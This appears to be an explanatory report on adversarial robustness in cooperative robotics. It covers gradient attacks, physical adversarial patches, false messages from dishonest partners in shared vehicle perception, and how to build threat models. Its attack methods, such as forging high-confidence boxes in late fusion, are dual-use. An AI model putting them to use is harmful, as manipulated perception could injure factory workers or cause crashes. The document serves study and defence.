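# Adversarial robustness of collaborative robots and shared perception

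## Cooperating robots and adversarial inputs

Robots cooperate when one relies on another robot or a person when deciding how to move. A self-driving car may accept measurements from the car ahead, and a factory arm may hand a part to a worker. Adversarial robustness is the ability of such a system to keep working safely when somebody deliberately manipulates what it relies on, whether with a printed pattern in front of a camera, a false message, or a teammate the attacker controls. The field combines machine-learning research on inputs that make a trained model give wrong answers with the older engineering practice of designing machines to fail safely.

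### From sensor to movement

Most robots that react to their surroundings run a similar chain of steps. A sensor, usually a camera or a lidar, produces a frame of data. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. A detector, nowadays a neural network, turns the frame into a list of objects, each with a class, a box around it and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into paths, a predictor extends each path a few seconds into the future, and a planner picks a route that avoids the predicted positions. A controller then turns the route into motor commands. Once the robot has moved, its sensors record a different view and the loop starts again. Some newer systems train one network to do several of these steps at once, but it is still easiest to follow an error by treating the steps as a chain.

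Perception errors can travel through tracking and prediction into planning. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a car in the next lane whose reported position is wrong by no more than about half a metre in any frame, always towards the victim's lane. No single frame looks alarming, but the tracker settles on the biased path, the predictor extends that path into a lane change, and the planner brakes even though the car never left its lane. Security research has mostly studied these stages separately. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviewed 89 studies of humanoid robot security and found only a few that followed an attack through more than one subsystem.

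### Three kinds of cooperation

In shared perception, robots send each other sensor data, or results computed from it, but each robot still chooses its own movements. In coordinated action, robots exchange intentions or agree on a joint plan, as when delivery robots decide which of them enters a narrow aisle first. When a robot works beside a person, the person typically sends it no data, so the robot has to perceive the person's body and predict the person's next movement. An attacker can therefore falsify the shared data in the first case, a robot's commitment in the second, and the robot's estimate of where the person's hand is in the third.

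*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a review of about 400 publications, separates shared perception from coordinated action, which surveys do not always do. It counts a method as coordinated action only if the shared information directly changes a joint policy, a trajectory or a control command, so better detections alone do not qualify.

This report uses two recurring examples. The CELL is a factory cell in which a camera-guided arm picks up parts and hands them to a worker at a bench. The camera locates both the part and the worker's hands, and the arm slows or stops when the hands come too near. Manufacturers sell such arms as "cobots", but the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 does not use the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to the application, according to Packaging News' *What's in a name?*. The change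 is sensible because an arm that can safely hand over a sponge may still be unsafe when handing over a blade.

The JUNCTION is a crossing where three cars and a roadside unit share their lidar data. *Mixed Signals* (Luo, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes a close counterpart in Sydney. Three lidar-equipped vehicles drove repeatedly through an intersection at rush hour, past a roadside unit with two lidars, all recording ten times a second. The researchers scored detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. AP for vehicles was 0.17 without sharing and between 0.59 and 0.85 with it, depending on the method. The 0.17 is low partly because detectors were expected to find every object that any participant's lidar could pick up, including those hidden from the vehicle in question. The comparison is a fair measure of what sharing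 adds, and the improvement explains why designers are willing to let a car depend on data from sources it doesn't know.

### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the phenomenon and showed that one altered image often misleads several different networks. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) used a similar search to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

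The now standard definition treats the attack as an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on fixed data, while the attacker Keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the data to increase the loss. The attacker's change is $\delta$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits its size. Here that size is $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$. For other attackers, the budget might limit the area of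 a sticker or the distance by which a car may misreport an object.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses arithmetic to show why tiny changes matter, and the calculation is easy to repeat for the CELL. Suppose its hand detector were a single linear formula that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a hand if the total is above zero. The image has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The current frame scores +1.5, so the detector reports a hand. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

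The best attack darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, ignoring the few pixels that are already fully black or white. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them together lower it by 2. The score falls to −0.5, and the robot drops the hand from its list of objects. In general, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. The same change per pixel on a 10 × 10 image would shift the score by only 0.02.

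Random noise of the same strength does almost no harm. If each pixel became lighter or darker at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves.

Real linear models behave this way. Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple classifier's error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% by changing each pixel by at most 0.25, which left the digits readable. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are also close to linear around any given input. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along a random one, and that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network. The linear argument therefore explains why inputs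 with many pixels give an attacker so much room to change the output, but it isn't a full theory of deep networks.

### How an attacker finds one

In a deep network the attacker cannot simply read off the weights' signs, but can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's signs. Projected gradient descent, the usual tool since Mądry and colleagues, takes many smaller steps:

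$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$, changes every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection $\Pi$, which brings any pixel outside the budget back within it. Because the search can get stuck, attackers repeat it from several random starting points within the budget.

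Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, and they allowed that isolated inputs with much higher losses might exist. A failed search of this kind therefore does not show that no adversarial example exists.

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which a white-box attacker has and a black-box attacker lacks. The usual workaround, already described by Biggio and colleagues, is to train a surrogate model on similar data, if possible with labels obtained by querying the victim model, and to attack the surrogate. Inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the victim as well, a property known as transfer. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to make commercial classifiers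 from Amazon and Google misclassify 96% and 89% of the adversarial inputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker saw only the label that a remote model returned for each input, yet 84% of the adversarial samples fooled a network hosted by MetaMind.

Keeping a model secret is thus a weak protection, and the model used by the cars at the junction may not be secret at all. Cars that share learned features usually run the same model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so an attacker who owns one of the cars can inspect its copy. The attacker needs an attack that transfers between models only when the cars run different ones.

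### Attacks on physical objects

An attacker probably cannot edit the CELL's camera images directly, but might be able to leave a printed pattern on a parts bin. The camera will record that pattern from varying distances and angles, in changing light, with some blur and noise, and in colours limited by the printer. A perturbation computed for one exact image usually stops working under such changes.

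Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by putting the changes inside the optimisation. They chose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$ (rotations, distances, lighting, camera noise, printing errors) and looked for one altered object $x'$ that makes the model output a chosen wrong class $y_t$ on average over all of them:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big]$$

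with a penalty for looking too different from the original. At each step the program draws a new sample of transformations and follows the average gradient. The group 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern they had optimised for the class "rifle" and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier answered "rifle" for 82 photographs and "turtle" for 2. A baseball with "espresso" as its target was less reliable, at 59. These were separate photographs given to an image classifier, with no robot moving in response.

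Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of conditions, such as different viewpoints. Partly for this reason, many physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a printable pattern that is limited in area but not designed to be invisible.

### Where a partner's data enters

Shared perception gives an attacker a route that avoids the victim's sensors altogether. Write the perception result of the ego vehicle, the one that receives the shared data and acts on it, as

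$$y = g(\text{own data},\ \text{partners' data})$$

where $g$ is the whole procedure that merges the data and detects objects. A dishonest partner replaces its honest contribution $a$ with $a+\delta$, and the result becomes $y' = g(\text{own data},\ a+\delta,\ \text{other partners' data})$. This is the same optimisation as before, except that $\delta$ arrives in a message. Nor does a digital signature help if the sender is an authenticated insider, a participant with valid credentials that sends false information, because the signature on the false message is genuine.

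The form of $\delta$ depends on what the partners exchange. In early fusion, they send raw sensor data, and the receiver merges the point clouds before detecting objects. In intermediate fusion, each partner runs the first part of the network and sends the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers that the rest of the network uses to detect objects. In late fusion, each partner detects objects on its own and sends only the bounding boxes. The table gives Luo and colleagues' results for vehicles at their Sydney intersection, with message sizes before compression.

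| Fusion level | What a partner sends | AP for vehicles | Average message (MB) | What an attacker must forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.17 | 0 | – |
| Early | Lidar points | 0.71 | 7.79 | Points that a real lidar could have recorded |
| Intermediate | Feature map | 0.71–0.85 | 4.19–19.36 | Numbers that still have the intended effect after merging |
| Late | Boxes | 0.59 | 0.11 | A box |

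Forging a detection is trivial in late fusion. Where several boxes overlap, the receiver normally keeps the one with the highest confidence, so Zhang and colleagues' attacker only has to send a shifted box with higher confidence than the correct one. Even without an attacker, late fusion cannot recover an object that every partner's detector missed. Intermediate fusion is harder to manipulate precisely, because the false features have to outweigh those from honest partners, which place the object where it really is. Most researchers focus on intermediate fusion, arguing that it offers much of the accuracy of sharing raw data with smaller messages. The Sydney figures support the smaller message size only when the features are compressed, since four of the six feature-sharing methods sent more data than early fusion did.

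Sharing does not always help, even without an attacker. One of the six methods scored 0.16 on pedestrians at the stricter of two thresholds for a correct match, below the detector's 0.21 without any partners.

People don't look at feature maps, so an attacker's changes to them don't need to be too small for a person to notice. In practice, the attacker is limited by the receiver's checks and the time available. Shared perception runs at 10 to 20 cycles per second, so the attacker has at most 50 to 100 milliseconds to compute a false message, without knowing what the other partners are sending in the same cycle.

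### Faults, unusual conditions and attacks

A robot's perception can be wrong because of a random fault, unusual conditions or a deliberate attack. A random fault occurs when something breaks or drifts, as with a dead pixel, a lost packet or a slow clock. Unusual conditions are ones the designers did not prepare the model for, even though everything works as built. In the CELL, this could be low sun through a loading door or a worker in gloves of an unfamiliar colour. In Sydney, two of the three vehicles carried lidars tilted 15 degrees downwards, which left the area behind them uncovered and made their data differ from their partners'. In a deliberate attack, an attacker chooses the error for its effect.

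Adversarial changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues found that a digit classifier kept 51% accuracy under heavy random noise but fell to 0% under much smaller adversarial changes. Training on noisy images also gives little protection. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with random changes to every pixel still misclassified 86% of adversarial examples, compared with 89% for a network without such training.

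Adversarial inputs also affect safety calculations that assume sensors fail independently. If two cameras each miss a hand once in a thousand frames, and their errors are independent, both will miss it in the same frame once in a million. An attacker removes that independence, because a pattern that misleads one camera's network will probably mislead the other's if both run the same model.

To the receiver, though, a fault and an attack can look identical. Luo and colleagues aligned their vehicles unusually well, to within 15 centimetres in position and 0.4 degrees in heading. At a distance of 50 metres, a heading error of that size displaces an object by a further 35 centimetres, for a total of half a metre. They also accepted timing differences of up to 50 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 70 centimetres. An honest partner at the JUNCTION can therefore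 misplace a car by as much as Zhang and colleagues' attacker does in a single frame. The only sign of an attack may be that the errors keep pointing in the direction that does harm.

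## Why research on cooperation often leaves out the attacker

A car at a junction can misreport a neighbouring car's position by half a metre, either by accident or on purpose, but most research on cooperation covers only the accidental case. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) reviews earlier work on shared perception and lists studies of lost messages, position errors and delays, but only a few in which a participant is malicious. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, describe a similar gap in cooperative AI, which studies how AI agents can learn to work together. Their working draft compares over 6,000 articles on attacks against classifiers and single agents with what they estimate to be fewer than half a dozen on attacks against cooperating agents.

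Writers on AI safety priorities have noticed the gap too. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call the subject "neglected and scattered across disciplines", and observe that AI safety research considers attacks but concentrates on single agents. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), developers testing a system before release usually imagine a malicious human user, not another AI agent. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, thought that research on robustness to changing conditions would be more useful if it focused more on the other agents around a system. All three works discuss AI agents in general, not only robots.

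### How much is missing

It would be an exaggeration to say that robotics as a whole neglects attackers. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of resilient multi-robot systems, reports that papers in the IEEE's engineering database with "resilient" or "resilience" as a keyword rose from 150 in 2000 to over 2,200 in 2021, and those on robustness from just under 5,000 to over 17,000. These counts cover all of engineering and many kinds of disturbance, so they can't show how many papers concern robots under attack. But there is enough work on that narrower subject to warrant its own survey, *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024), and control theorists have long designed rules that let a team agree even when some members deliberately send false information.

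However, much of this older work deals with simpler systems. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, classical security research on networked control typically assumes a few state variables, linear dynamics and a fixed controller. A partner's feature map, by contrast, can be several megabytes, and a neural network interprets it. The gap is largest for robots that both learn and cooperate.

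The founders of cooperative AI also recognized that agents can lie. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues list "overcoming mistrust and deception" among the problems of communication. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that malicious agents may have no motive to use the bargaining methods designed for them. Yet researchers seldom include lying agents in their experiments, and there are several possible reasons for that.

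### One reward for the whole team

Researchers who train robots to cooperate usually start from a formal problem called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by eight components:

$$G = (N,\; S,\; \Omega,\; O,\; A,\; P,\; r,\; \gamma)$$

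A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process can model two delivery robots that approach a narrow aisle from opposite ends. It is decentralised because each robot chooses its own action, and partially observable because neither sees the whole state. $N$ is the set of robots, and $S$ is the set of possible states, such as where both robots really are. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and the function $O$ determines what each robot observes in a given state. $A$ is the set of joint actions, with one action per robot, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. The reward is $r$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

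A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from past observations. Training looks for the joint policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $\mathbf{a}_t$ the joint action at time $t$. The reward $r$ carries no index for the individual robot, since every robot receives the same number. A robot that lied to its partner and caused a collision would lower its own score by as much as its partner's, so training teaches robots not to lie, and gives them no reason to prepare for a partner that does.

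Suppose the team earns 1 point for a completed trip and loses 10 for a collision. The first robot can enter whenever the other reports that it is waiting, or it can ignore the report and creep forward using its own sensors, which is safe but slow and earns 0.6. If the report is false with probability $p$, entering earns $(1-p)\times 1 - p \times 10 = 1-11p$ on average, so trusting the report is better when $p$ is below 0.4/11, or about 3.6%. In training, $p$ is close to zero, so the robot learns to trust the report. An attacker who controls the other robot can then send a false report whenever the first robot is about to enter, and each resulting collision leaves the team 11 points worse off than a completed trip would.

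To include the attacker, a researcher would hand one robot, $k$, to an opponent and train the rest for the worst it could do:

$$\max_{\pi^{-k}}\;\min_{\hat\pi^{k}}\; J(\pi^{-k},\hat\pi^{k})$$

Here $\pi^{-k}$ is the policy of the remaining robots and $\hat\pi^{k}$ is the opponent's policy. Including the opponent adds one symbol to the notation but requires a good deal more computation, because the opponent has to keep learning too.

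Some researchers have already trained cooperating agents against defectors that learn to exploit them. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), these agents scored about 1.2 to 1.5 on a measure of a defector's advantage, where 1 means that defecting gains nothing, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for agents trained with a fixed adversary. But the defectors were trained only to gain a larger share for themselves, and they gained least when several defected at once, because little was left to take. That would not deter a saboteur. Still, the shared reward looks more like a convenient default than an obstacle, and it explains why researchers start without an attacker better than it explains why so many never add one.

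### Tests with honest partners

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule, and researchers in a field largely try to improve what it measures. In shared perception, the usual score is average precision with honest partners. Several recent papers also test robustness, but to problems that occur by chance rather than deliberate attacks. *DSRC* (2024) aimed to establish a robustness benchmark and simulated six problems: missing lidar beams, motion blur, fog, snow, interference between sensors, and a change of sensor. *Diff-KD* (2026) used seven types of corruption.

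*CoAnchor* (2026) combined errors in the partners' reported positions with communication delay. In its hardest combined test on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by real vehicles, its method reached an AP of 0.67 at the looser matching threshold and 0.44 at the stricter one, compared with 0.61 and 0.38 for a strong alternative. These gains are useful because real cars have both problems. But the errors in such a test are not biased toward causing a crash, which a buyer who reads "robust" in a title could easily miss.

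Research on robots that coordinate their movements has a similar problem at the step after perception. In *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025) point out that most methods treat the output of a learned detector as a reliable measurement. They ran 16 experiments with two small quadrotors that located themselves relative to a ground vehicle and coordinated over Wi-Fi, while an attack altered one quadrotor's images. To their knowledge, nobody had studied in real-time experiments how such attacks affect a robot team's stability, although researchers had named adversarial examples twelve years earlier.

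Research on cooperation probably leaves out the attacker more because of its benchmarks than because of how it formally defines the problem. A researcher working alone can add an attacker to the equations, but a new benchmark score is of little use until other groups report it too.

### Counting failures

Safety engineers have a different reason for leaving the attacker out. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) gives the traditional formula for safety risk as likelihood times severity. Engineers can measure how likely a relay or valve is to fail because parts of the same type wear out at a fairly steady rate. Many standards set targets for this likelihood, using safety levels that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes as "somewhat akin to tolerable failure rates".

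Write $u$ for a condition the robot may meet, $p(u)$ for how often it arises by chance, and $h(u)$ for the harm that follows. Ordinary safety analysis estimates the left-hand quantity below, but an attacker who can bring about any condition in a set $\mathcal{C}$ aims for the right-hand one:

$$\sum_u p(u)\,h(u) \qquad\text{against}\qquad \max_{u\in\mathcal{C}}\,h(u)$$

*The Notion of Security Risk* argues that safety analysis takes the probability of harm from how often a bad state occurs "in the wild", but an attacker can provoke that state on purpose. For example, a certain combination of glare and glove pattern might make a robot cell's detector miss a hand. If that combination came up by chance once in ten million handovers, a factory with a thousand handovers a day would see it about once in 27 years. An attacker who had discovered the combination and could get the gloves printed could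 produce it the next day.

*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) gives an example from cars, whose electronic units communicate over a shared line called a CAN bus. The bus very rarely fails by accident, but an intruder with access to it can easily block it. Engineers also cannot simply estimate a rate for attacks and add it to the failure rate. In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a 2015 post to a system-safety mailing list, Peter Bishop noted that random causes have a fairly constant likelihood, while deliberate ones vary and keep increasing in number as people invent new attacks.

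Failure rates describe learned models poorly even without an attacker. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that methods built on random hardware failures do not suit software, whose failures come from its design, and suit machine-learning models even less. A detector that misses a hand in a certain glove will miss it every time it is given the same image.

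IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, tells engineers to consider malevolent or unauthorised action when they look for hazards, but it doesn't specify the security measures. In practice, safety and security engineers have worked separately. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) called this separation increasingly untenable, and *Secure Robotics* (Haskard and Herath, 2025) was still proposing a framework to join the two fields.

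### Security as somebody else's job

The separation lets safety engineers assume that security is in place. For example, the OPC Foundation's specification for safety messages between industrial machines explicitly covers only functional safety, and its compliance tests leave out security on the assumption that the underlying communication methods already provide enough. The specification itself is reasonable, because it requires a separate threat analysis of the finished installation. However, whoever performs that analysis may check only the network, and not whether a correctly delivered message is true.

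Existing practice partly supports that worry. *Robot cybersecurity, a review*, which drew on publications, questionnaires at robotics forums and research on attacks, found that users of the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software, concentrate their protection on the perimeter. Gleirscher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the security of cobots had received "hardly any attention at all". Much of their discussion concerns access rights, intrusion detection and repeated checks that the right worker is at the controls. These measures keep strangers out, which matters a great deal for a factory arm, but they do not stop an authenticated insider or a patterned sticker that never touches the network.

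### What the 82,620 experiments found

Leaving out the attacker would do little harm if teams that cooperate better also resisted attacks better. Li and colleagues tested whether they do, using 18 tasks across four simulated environments built from real robots or real data: robotic hands that manipulate objects, a swarm of quadrotors, traffic control, and voltage control in a power grid. For each task, they trained teams with common learning algorithms and varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) one at a time. This produced 34 variants, each trained from five random starting points.

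They then measured each team once without disturbance and under 13 kinds of uncertainty:

| What they disturbed | How | Whom it affected | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, a white-box gradient attack, or a learned attack | All agents (budget 0.1) or one agent (0.2) | 6 |
| Actions | A random, a greedy worst-case, or a learned harmful policy | All agents (0.1) or one agent (0.2) | 6 |
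| Environment | Changed properties such as mass or velocity, with the worst of 50 runs counted | The whole task | 1 |

Each of the 13 kinds of disturbance counts twice, once for robustness and once for resilience. Adding the undisturbed test gives 27 settings, for a total of $5\times27\times18\times34 = 82{,}620$ experiments. This implies about 3,000 trained teams, each measured in 27 ways.

Li and colleagues complain that other researchers use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, and they define the two separately. Robustness is the reward a team collects while the disturbance $u$ continues:

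$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Resilience is the reward it collects after the disturbance has ended, starting from the state $s_u$ in which the disturbance left it at time $t_u$:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

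$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of disturbances, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_u$ are the distributions of normal and disturbed starting states. The disturbance $u$ acts while the policy runs only in the first formula. A quadrotor swarm is robust if it holds formation while one member receives false positions, and resilient if it regroups once an attack that scattered it has stopped. Li and colleagues found some policies that were robust but not resilient, and others that were resilient but not robust.

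Prorok and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience differently. They call a team robust if it withstands bounded disturbances without changing its structure, and resilient if it survives unforeseen ones by reorganising itself, for instance by giving a lost robot's task to another. Li and colleagues' teams never reorganise in this sense, because their policy stays fixed. Anyone comparing two "resilient" systems should check which definition their designers used. In the CELL, resilience in either sense does not protect the worker if the system recovers only after the arm has struck them.

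Teams that cooperated better tended to be more robust and more resilient under mild disturbance. The link weakened almost linearly as the disturbance did more damage (r = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience). A designer who expects only small errors can therefore gain some robustness just by improving cooperation, but should not count on it against a strong attack.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. Teams that coped with disturbed actions could still fail when their observations were wrong, and teams that coped with a small disturbance to every member could fail under a larger one aimed at a single member. Li and colleagues call these kinds "uncorrelated", which slightly overstates their result. Their statistical tests show that correlations are significantly weaker between kinds than within them, but not that they are zero.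 Adding slight noise to every car at the JUNCTION is still a poor test of what happens when one car sends badly wrong data.

The learning algorithm also affected robustness. MADDPG, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, was more robust to disturbed actions. MAPPO and HAPPO, whose policies become nearly deterministic by the end of training, were more robust to disturbed observations. Teams seem to learn to tolerate roughly what they encountered in training, which may explain why robustness fails to carry over.

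Designers do not always have to sacrifice cooperation for robustness. Choosing the best hyperparameters for each task improved cooperation by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The same settings also improved these measures for ERNIE, a training method designed for robustness, by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96% respectively. Helpful changes included a higher learning rate for the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, and early stopping, or keeping the best version of a team rather than the last. Parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, often made all three measures worse, partly because every agent then has the same weaknesses.

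Some of this gain comes from the selection method. Li and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the three measures combined, and their early stopping saves the version that scores best on the same combination, so the saved version can hardly do worse than the final one. A designer who wants to copy this method needs to know in advance which disturbances to score against.

The attacks were also limited. In the action tests, the attacked agent follows the mixture $\epsilon\hat\pi+(1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the harmful policy, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ its normal policy still has 80% of the weight. A Byzantine robot, a team member that may behave in any way, would have $\epsilon = 1$. Both definitions also average over $\mathcal{U}$, so a team can score well overall and still fail badly under one attack. The study gives good evidence that the benefit of cooperation fades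 under stronger attacks, but it doesn't show how a team performs when one member is wholly hostile.

### The case for assuming honest partners

Many researchers leave out the attacker deliberately, with good arguments. Ordinary failures are far more common, and Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani themselves stress that learned perception fails unpredictably even without an attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) searched surveys, research papers and a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems for "real-world" cases and found eight. It also considers whether the attacker in such cases had an easier way to reach the same goal, and whether the attack would have reached it at all. A team with a limited budget will usually prevent more injuries by fixing glare and lost messages than by defending against attacks. The count is weaker evidence about shared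 perception, because researchers still test it mostly on recorded or simulated data, so attackers have had few working systems to attack.

Crude attacks also take less effort than clever ones. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that somebody who wants a car to ignore a stop sign can cover or remove it without optimising anything. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) concludes that researchers should deal with simple, likely attackers first, since a system that fails against them will also fail against an expert with the same freedom to act. This is a strong argument against spending years on invisible pixel changes, but a much weaker one for trusting partners, because in late fusion a partner can carry out a crude attack by sending a false box.

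Another reason is that cars benefit from their partners' data, as the Sydney results showed, and still do when there are ordinary faults. Across its seven types of corruption, *Diff-KD* beat a vehicle working alone by an average of 0.22 in AP at the looser threshold and 0.39 at the stricter one on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and by 0.11 and 0.09 on DAIR-V2X. A car that refuses all help because one partner might send false data loses this benefit every day to avoid a rare event. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) adds that, for AI in general, cooperation lets agents act together against rogue ones. Researchers also have little reason to secure a method before anyone has made it work.

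This is probably the best reason to start with honest partners, and Li and colleagues' results for mild disturbance support it. It is a less convincing reason to keep assuming that partners are honest. Prorok and colleagues cite evidence that systems designed for efficiency become brittle under disturbance. Parameter sharing, for example, is chosen to speed up learning but can leave every agent with the same weakness. A designer who discovers this late may have to retrain the whole team.

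Finally, cooperation itself offers protection, because extra observers can expose a false report. If one car at the junction reports a lorry in an empty lane, two other cars and the roadside unit may be able to see that the lane is empty. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) describes several defences that compare partners' reports with the receiver's own view or with each other. A robot working alone has no other reports to check against, so a team may be harder to deceive than any of its members.

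How much protection comparing reports gives depends on how the receiver combines the evidence. A partner that reports ninety-nine objects correctly and leaves out one approaching car will look trustworthy on average, but that omission can cause a crash during a left turn across traffic. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* therefore limits the trust a partner receives based on its worst assessed report. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) found that a physical object placed in the scene can corrupt how defences that rely on consistency judge whom to trust. Sharing also helps most when one partner sees a car that is hidden from everyone else, but in that case nobody else can check whether the car is really there.

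## Deciding which attackers to plan for

Comparing partners' reports only helps if enough of the partners are honest, so a designer has to decide how many dishonest ones to plan for. That number belongs in the threat model, a written statement of what an attacker can do and what the system must still prevent. In *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026) list possible attackers on connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), including lone hackers, disgruntled employees, organised crime and states. They recommend stating the threat model explicitly because these attackers differ so much in motive and ability.

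In the terms used earlier for attacks and failure rates, a threat model defines $\mathcal{C}$, the set of conditions an attacker can bring about. The designer's requirement is then

$$\max_{u\in\mathcal{C}(T,K,B,k)} h(u)\;\le\; H$$

where $h(u)$ is again the harm from condition $u$, and $H$ is the most harm the designer will accept. The set depends on what the attacker can touch ($T$), what they know ($K$), their budget of time and money ($B$) and how many participants they control ($k$). Giving the attacker more of any of these can add conditions to the set but never removes one. A system that is safe against a strong attacker is therefore also safe against every weaker one, while safety against a weak attacker implies nothing about a strong one. Planning for the strongest imaginable attacker isn't practical either, because the only car that no partner can deceive is one that ignores its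 partners.

### Writing the threat model

It makes sense to start with the harm, since that determines what to measure. In the CELL, the worst outcome is that the arm strikes the worker's hand, and a lesser one is that it keeps stopping for no reason. Karachristou and Clark's *Impact of security on safety* presents a threat model for a cobot that welds metal parts, including an attacker who deliberately triggers the safety functions to halt the robot. A test for injury has to count the hands the system fails to detect and measure how close the arm gets to the worker, whereas a test for sabotage counts stops when nobody is near. A defence can improve one result and worsen the other. For example, halting the arm whenever the camera image looks suspicious makes the worker safer, but it also lets anyone with a suspicious-looking sticker stop production.

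The same choice arises at the junction. Zhang and colleagues (2026) considered attackers who shift the apparent position of an approaching car either towards the victim's lane, which causes needless braking, or away from it, which raises the risk of a collision. They mainly tested the shift towards the lane, because suitable situations are common in recordings of normal driving. The shift away needs dangerous traffic, so they tested it in simulation. Readers mainly concerned with collisions should check which shift a test covered.

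The next decision is what the attacker can touch:

- Someone who can reach only the scene might leave a printed pattern there, so the tests need real objects seen from many angles.
- Someone who can interfere with a sensor might point a laser at a lidar, and a second sensor of a different type may expose the error.
- Someone who can send messages can report false detections, which the receiver can compare with other partners' reports.
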